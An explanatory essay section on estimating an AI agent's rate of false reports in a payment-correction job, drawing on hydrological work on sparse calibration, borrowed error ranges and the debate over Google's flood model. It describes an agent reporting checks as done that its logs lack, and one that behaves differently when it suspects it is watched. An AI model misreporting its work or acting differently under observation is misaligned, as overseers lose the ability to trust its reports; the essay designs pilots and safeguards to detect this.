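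With fewer than four measurements, the predictions matched the ten-year record poorly. They were clearly better with eight or more, but measuring on more than about 32 days added little. Four or eight randomly chosen days gave a typical NSE of 0.54, and six evenly spaced days gave 0.59. Calibration on all ten years gives about 0.8 in most of these basins, so six visits produce a usable model, but a less accurate one than a long gauge record would.

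High flows were the most useful to measure. Seibert and Beven tried two ways of choosing them: the highest flow in each two-month period, or the year's highest flow and then five days when the river was falling. Both did better on average than evenly spaced days, while days of low or average flow did worse. Measurements on a falling river show how fast the basin drains, which the bucket's *a* describes. High flows also count more in the score because squared errors are largest there, so someone forecasting droughts might do better to measure in a dry August.

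Measuring on poorly chosen days sometimes made the predictions worse than not measuring. This can happen when the rain record for one of the days is wrong, or when all the days have low flow. Seibert and Beven assumed that the hydrologist could be at the river on the day of its highest flow, which she can't know in advance, so they describe their results as a best case. These Swedish rivers also rise and fall slowly, so a measurement from one visit can represent the whole day's flow.

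The average of 100 parameter sets beat the single best set in almost every case. An earlier study that Seibert and Beven cite kept only the best set and needed 100 to 350 days of data for reliable parameters.

### The arithmetic of a clean pilot

Applying this to an agent is an inference, and the agent's pilot has to be much longer. A flow measurement is a number, so it rules out many values of *a* at once. But a task has only two outcomes, and even an agent that often makes false reports will report truthfully on most tasks. Eight tasks without a false report are compatible with a false-report rate as high as 31 percent.

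If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false report in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 2,000 tasks, the bound is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 15 per 10,000. The table shows how likely a clean pilot would be at several true rates.

| True rate per 10,000 | Expected false reports in 2,000 tasks | Chance of none |
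|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 15 | 3 | 5% |
| 24 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 36 | 7.2 | 0.07% |
| 90 | 18 | Practically zero |

The company first forecast 24, with a rough range starting at 3. A clean pilot would be strong evidence against 24 but would leave 3 entirely plausible.

Suppose the pilot instead finds 12 false reports, or 60 per 10,000 tasks. Considering chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be from about 31 to 105. The company can combine this result with the forecast by treating the forecast as a smaller, earlier pilot. The forecast's range of 36 to 200 is about as informative as six false reports in 600 tasks. Adding the two gives 18 false reports in 2,600 tasks, or 69 per 10,000. The combined rate is closer to the pilot's because the pilot supplies 2,000 of the 2,600 tasks.

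A clean pilot would be so unlikely under the forecast that one of them must be wrong, and the company should find out which instead of simply averaging the two results. The bound of 15 depends on four conditions, any of which could fail.

The tasks have to be independent. If the 2,000 tasks came from 100 messages with 20 changes each, and all the reports in a message tend to be true or false together, the pilot amounts to only 100 trials. The company could then conclude only that fewer than 3 percent of messages contain false reports. Bank outages cause a similar problem, because a pilot that runs for one quiet week may miss them all.

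The reviewers have to catch the false reports. The company can test this by planting 50 fake logs among the real ones. If the reviewers find only 25, the bound doubles to 30.

The pilot also has to take place in the regime the company wants to forecast, with the same model version, permissions and users.

Finally, the agent must not behave differently because it is in a pilot, as one that aims to satisfy its checker might.

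The last condition conflicts with safety, because close supervision makes a pilot safer but less like unattended work. The payment job offers a way around this, because clerks can undo a change until the nightly payment run. The company could send the agent a random fifth of a month's requests, about 2,000 tasks. Each afternoon, the two employees who used to do the job would compare the agent's reports with its logs and correct any wrong changes before the payment run. The agent would get the same instructions and tools as in the real job, with no mention of a pilot. It could still guess that someone is checking, so the company should keep reading a random sample of logs after the launch.

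### Which tasks to sample first

Requests to correct misspelled names are the safest to start with, but the company would learn little from them about changes to account numbers. They are like the low-flow days in Sweden, while a task in which something prevents the agent from completing a check is like a flood peak.

About 2 percent of lookups normally time out, so 2,000 ordinary tasks would include only about 40 timeouts. The company can add 200 tasks in which it makes the lookup fail on purpose, with an employee doing the real lookup before the payment run. If the agent falsely reports a check in 60 of the 200, the rate is 30 percent, with a sampling error range of about 24 to 37 percent. Multiplying by the 2 percent timeout rate gives 60 false reports per 10,000 tasks, with a range of 47 to 74, which is narrower than the range from 2,000 ordinary tasks.

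The 200 extra tasks measure only one cause, though. If the agent sometimes skips a lookup that would have worked, only the ordinary tasks can reveal it. The company therefore needs both samples, and it must weight them by how common each kind of task is in the real job:

overall rate = Σ (share of real tasks of this kind × rate within this kind)

Simply pooling the 12 false reports in ordinary tasks with the 60 in the extra tasks would give 72 in 2,200, or 327 per 10,000, which is more than five times too high.

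The next requests to measure are those the archive lacked, such as a message with 40 changes or a request to verify an account at a bank the lookup service doesn't cover. These are rare, so the company might send all of them, rather than a fifth, to the agent during the pilot and again weight the results. Tasks whose mistakes nobody could undo before the payment run should stay in the sandbox.

### Borrowing an error range

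A forecast needs a range even before a pilot, and hydrologists have tested a way to estimate one for ungauged river basins from gauged ones. *Transferring global uncertainty estimates from gauged to ungauged catchments* (Bourgin, Andréassian and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to 907 French basins with two river models.

They start with the gauged neighbors of the ungauged basin, four for one model and seven for the other. They treat each neighbor as if it had no gauge and predict its flow with parameters from its own neighbors. Then they divide the recorded flow by the predicted flow for each day and sort these ratios into ten groups by predicted flow. Within each group, they pool the ratios from all the neighbors and find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5 percent. Finally, they predict the flow of the ungauged river and multiply it by the two values from the group that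 matches that flow.

Suppose the prediction for the ungauged river is 20 cubic meters per second, and the two values for flows of that rank are 0.6 and 1.7. The 90 percent range is then 12 to 34. (These numbers are invented.)

Treating the neighbors as ungauged matters because borrowing parameters adds error. When Bourgin and colleagues instead calibrated the model for each neighbor on its own records, the errors were smaller, so the ranges were narrower and contained the true flow less often.

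In the median basin, the ranges contained the true flow on 89 percent of days with one model and 90 percent with the other, almost exactly as intended. They were also narrow enough to be informative, typically less than half as wide as a fixed band covering the river's usual flows. But in about one basin in seven, the ranges contained the true flow on fewer than 70 percent of days. A hydrologist at an ungauged river has no flow record to check whether hers is one of these basins.

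The ranges also became less reliable when the researchers excluded all donors within a certain distance, up to 200 kilometers. The errors grew with distance, but the borrowed ranges didn't widen enough to cover them. An agent entering a regime unlike any tested one is in a comparable position.

The payment company can calculate the same kind of ratio from its first hold-out tests by dividing each measured rate by its forecast. The four ratios are 0.8 for coding, 0.125 for support, 2 for research and 5 for data cleaning. Multiplying the first forecast of 24 by the smallest and largest ratios gives a range of 3 to 120. Four ratios are too few for a 90 percent range, whereas Bourgin and colleagues had thousands of daily ratios.

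Bourgin and colleagues group their ratios because errors differ between low and high flows. If the company similarly keeps only the two regimes where the agent mostly works alone, the ratios are 2 and 5, and the range is 48 to 120. This range includes the replay results of 60 and 90, which is mildly encouraging. But the range comes from only two regimes, and the company chose the grouping after seeing the errors.

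### Writing the forecast down

A forecast that somebody else can check needs more than a number. For the payment job, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent reports a check as done, and the log contains no such check |
| Regime | This model version, with twelve clerks, about 30 steps per task, write access to the payment database and no review before a change takes effect |
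| Rate | 90 per 10,000 tasks |
| Range | 36 to 200; the part above 131 is a judgment |
| Donors | Replay of 3,000 archived requests, checked against real data cleaning |
| Assumptions | Each request needs one lookup, 2 percent of lookups time out, and the agent's goal doesn't change when it thinks nobody is checking |
| Refuted by | 2 or fewer false reports, or 54 or more, in the first 2,000 randomly chosen tasks |

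The numbers in the last row follow from the range. A true rate of 36 would produce 2 or fewer false reports in 2,000 tasks only about 2.5 percent of the time, and a rate of 200 would produce 54 or more about 2 percent of the time. The company's first range of 3 to 190 would have been consistent with any count from 0 to about 50, so few results could have refuted it.

The company should publish the table and the grading instruction before the pilot starts, as OpenAI did with its first forecasts for GPT-5.4. Otherwise, once it sees how many lookups timed out, it will be tempted to count them as checks. It should also check its assumptions. If 6 percent of lookups time out during the pilot and false reports triple, the company was wrong about how often the bank's service times out, but its prediction of how the agent handles timeouts may still be correct.

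The table covers one behavior. Putting one employee's account number in another's record is rarer and more harmful, and needs its own table.

### Google's flood forecasts and their critics

Forecasters can follow all this advice and still disagree about whether a system is ready for use. Hydrologists have disagreed in this way about Google's global flood model, with both sides working from the same published predictions.

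Nearing and colleagues claimed that the model reliably predicts extreme floods in ungauged basins, and that it predicts five-year floods about as well as GloFAS predicts one-year floods. Google built it into a free warning service for more than 80 countries. The researchers cite a World Bank estimate that raising flood warnings in developing countries to the standard of developed ones would save 23,000 lives a year. The model's advantage over GloFAS was smaller for rarer floods. For one-year floods, it did better at 64 percent of gauges. For ten-year floods, it did better at 49 percent and at least as well at 76 percent.

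In a conference abstract, *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models*, Razavi, Li and colleagues (2025) said that Nearing and colleagues' paper had "multiple critical flaws" that inflate the model's apparent skill. The same group made its full case, in more measured terms, in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (Li, Razavi and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the results depend on several subjective choices whose effects Nearing and colleagues had not tested.

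One choice is what counts as a flood. Nearing and colleagues calculated the size of, say, a ten-year flood twice for each river, once from the recorded flows and once from the model's output. They counted a hit when each series crossed its own threshold. Suppose a river's ten-year flood is 100 cubic meters per second, but the model underestimates flows, so the threshold calculated from its output is 70. If the river reaches 110 and the model predicts 75, Nearing and colleagues count a hit. Li and colleagues count a miss, because 75 is far below a real ten-year flood. Separate thresholds can also penalize a good prediction. If the model's threshold is 105 and it predicts 102 when the river reaches 101, the prediction is off by only 1 but counts as a miss.

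Nearing and colleagues also chose to count a hit when the two crossings came within two days of each other. Li and colleagues object that an estimate of today's flow is useless for preparation if the flood came two days ago. When they required both crossings on the same day and kept the separate thresholds, the median F1 score for five-year floods fell from about 0.42 to below 0.20.

Li and colleagues also question the word "extreme", since the original results stop at ten-year floods, and early-action plans in Zambia use a 20-year threshold. Only about 260 of the 5,065 basins they examined have a 100-year flood on record, so they pooled the floods from all basins. The table compares the original scoring with a strict version that uses the recorded threshold for both series and requires the predicted and recorded floods to fall on the same day. All the figures are for estimates of the current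 day's flow.

| Flood | Missed, original scoring | Missed, strict scoring | False warnings, original scoring | False warnings, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

"False warnings" is the share of the model's warnings with no flood of that size at the same time or within the allowed time afterwards. For ten-year floods, the figures give an F1 of about 0.33 with the original scoring and 0.06 with the strict scoring, for the same model and rivers.

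Each scoring method suits a different question. An ungauged river has no recorded threshold, so a warning service has to use the model's own. The original method therefore comes close to testing the service's task of warning that a flood will be unusually large for that river. Li and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters sometimes use separate thresholds to correct for models that run consistently high or low. But a town with a levee built for 100 cubic meters per second needs to know whether the water will exceed 100, so the strict threshold is better there. It is less reliable for the rarest floods, because a 100-year threshold is usually extrapolated from a few decades of data.

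The same-day rule may be too strict for a large river that stays in flood for weeks, and a two-day tolerance is too lenient for a small one that floods and recedes overnight. A fair test would probably set the tolerance by basin size.

Under either scoring, the model did better than GloFAS overall, as Li and colleagues concede. Under either scoring, it also missed most ten-year or larger floods, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of reliability on extreme events. The choice of scoring matters most for deciding whether the warnings for smaller floods are good enough to act on.

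That decision also depends on what warnings people would otherwise have. Li and colleagues argue that beating GloFAS proves little where a local agency runs a model calibrated to its own rivers, and that a global model should be tested against such local models before anyone calls it ready. This objection is strong in a country with a good forecasting office. People in a village with no warnings at all might reasonably want a system that catches a third of ten-year floods and gives two false alarms for each correct one. But they might also stop heeding the warnings after several false alarms, a danger that Li and colleagues emphasize.

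Nearing and colleagues commented on a draft of the critique but appear to have published no direct reply. Google has released the code for the 2024 model and for an upgraded one. According to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*, the upgraded model now produces the public forecasts, so the error rates in the table don't describe the current service. To find out whether the upgraded model is better at rare floods, someone would have to score it both ways.

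### How scoring can decide the verdict on an agent

The payment company could just as easily reach opposite verdicts on its agent, depending on what it counts. Suppose its policy allows a false report rate of 1 percent, and the pilot finds 12 false reports in 2,000 tasks. The agent passes at 0.6 percent. If the company counts messages instead of tasks, about 21 percent of messages with 40 changes would contain a false report, and the agent fails. If it counts only tasks in which a lookup timed out, the rate is about 30 percent.

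The timing rule also affects the rate. Suppose that in 5 of the 12 cases, the agent reported at two o'clock that it had done a lookup but didn't do it until four, before the payment run. The rate is 60 per 10,000 if these cases count and 35 if they don't. The lower rate is the right one for estimating wrong payments, while the higher one shows how far a clerk can trust what the agent has just written. The company should publish both and decide before the pilot which one its policy refers to.

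It also needs a fair comparison. The two employees who did the job by hand probably wrote "verified" a few times without looking, and their old logs would show how often. An agent that does this in 60 of every 10,000 tasks is an improvement if they did it in 100, but twelve times worse if they did it in 5, even if it does better than last year's model.

### When to proceed, limit, measure more or decline

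To decide, the company needs to know how many false reports it can tolerate. Suppose 1 in 20 false reports leads to a wrong payment, and each wrong payment costs $2,000 to fix. A false report then costs $100 on average. If the agent saves $15,000 a month on 10,000 tasks, it breaks even at 150 false reports a month. The forecast range of 36 to 200 includes that figure, while the pilot's range of 31 to 105 lies below it.

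| Decision | When it is justified | In the payment job |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The whole range is below the tolerable rate, people can reverse the harm, and monitoring would reveal a change | After the pilot, for ordinary requests |
| Limit the deployment | The range includes the tolerable rate, or a rare failure would be very costly, and a restriction would contain the harm | Before the pilot, and for changes to account numbers |
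| Measure more | The range includes the tolerable rate, and an affordable sample could settle the matter | For messages with many changes |
| Decline to forecast | No tested regime is relevant, reviewers can't detect the behavior, or its rate depends on people who will adapt | For fraudulent requests |

A good restriction works whatever the true rate is. In this job, software could compare every report with the log and hold back any change whose check is missing from the log. That would stop most false reports from causing harm, and it may cost less than the pilot. It would not catch an agent that truthfully reports a lookup but looked up the wrong account, so the company might also require a person to confirm each new account number.

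More measurement is worthwhile only if it can change the decision. Showing that employees are mixed up in fewer than 1 of every 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks without a mix-up, or two and a half years at the company's volume. By then, the company will have replaced the model, so confirming each new account number is the better way to handle that risk.

Declining to forecast a behavior is sometimes more honest than giving a range that covers every possible outcome. Fraudsters will adapt to the agent, so last year's cases are weak evidence of next year's success rate. If the company later wants the agent to release payments itself, it will have no tested regime on which to base a forecast and no nightly delay in which to correct mistakes. It can still decide without a forecast, either by withholding the permission or by capping the total the agent can release in a day at a sum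 the company can afford to lose.
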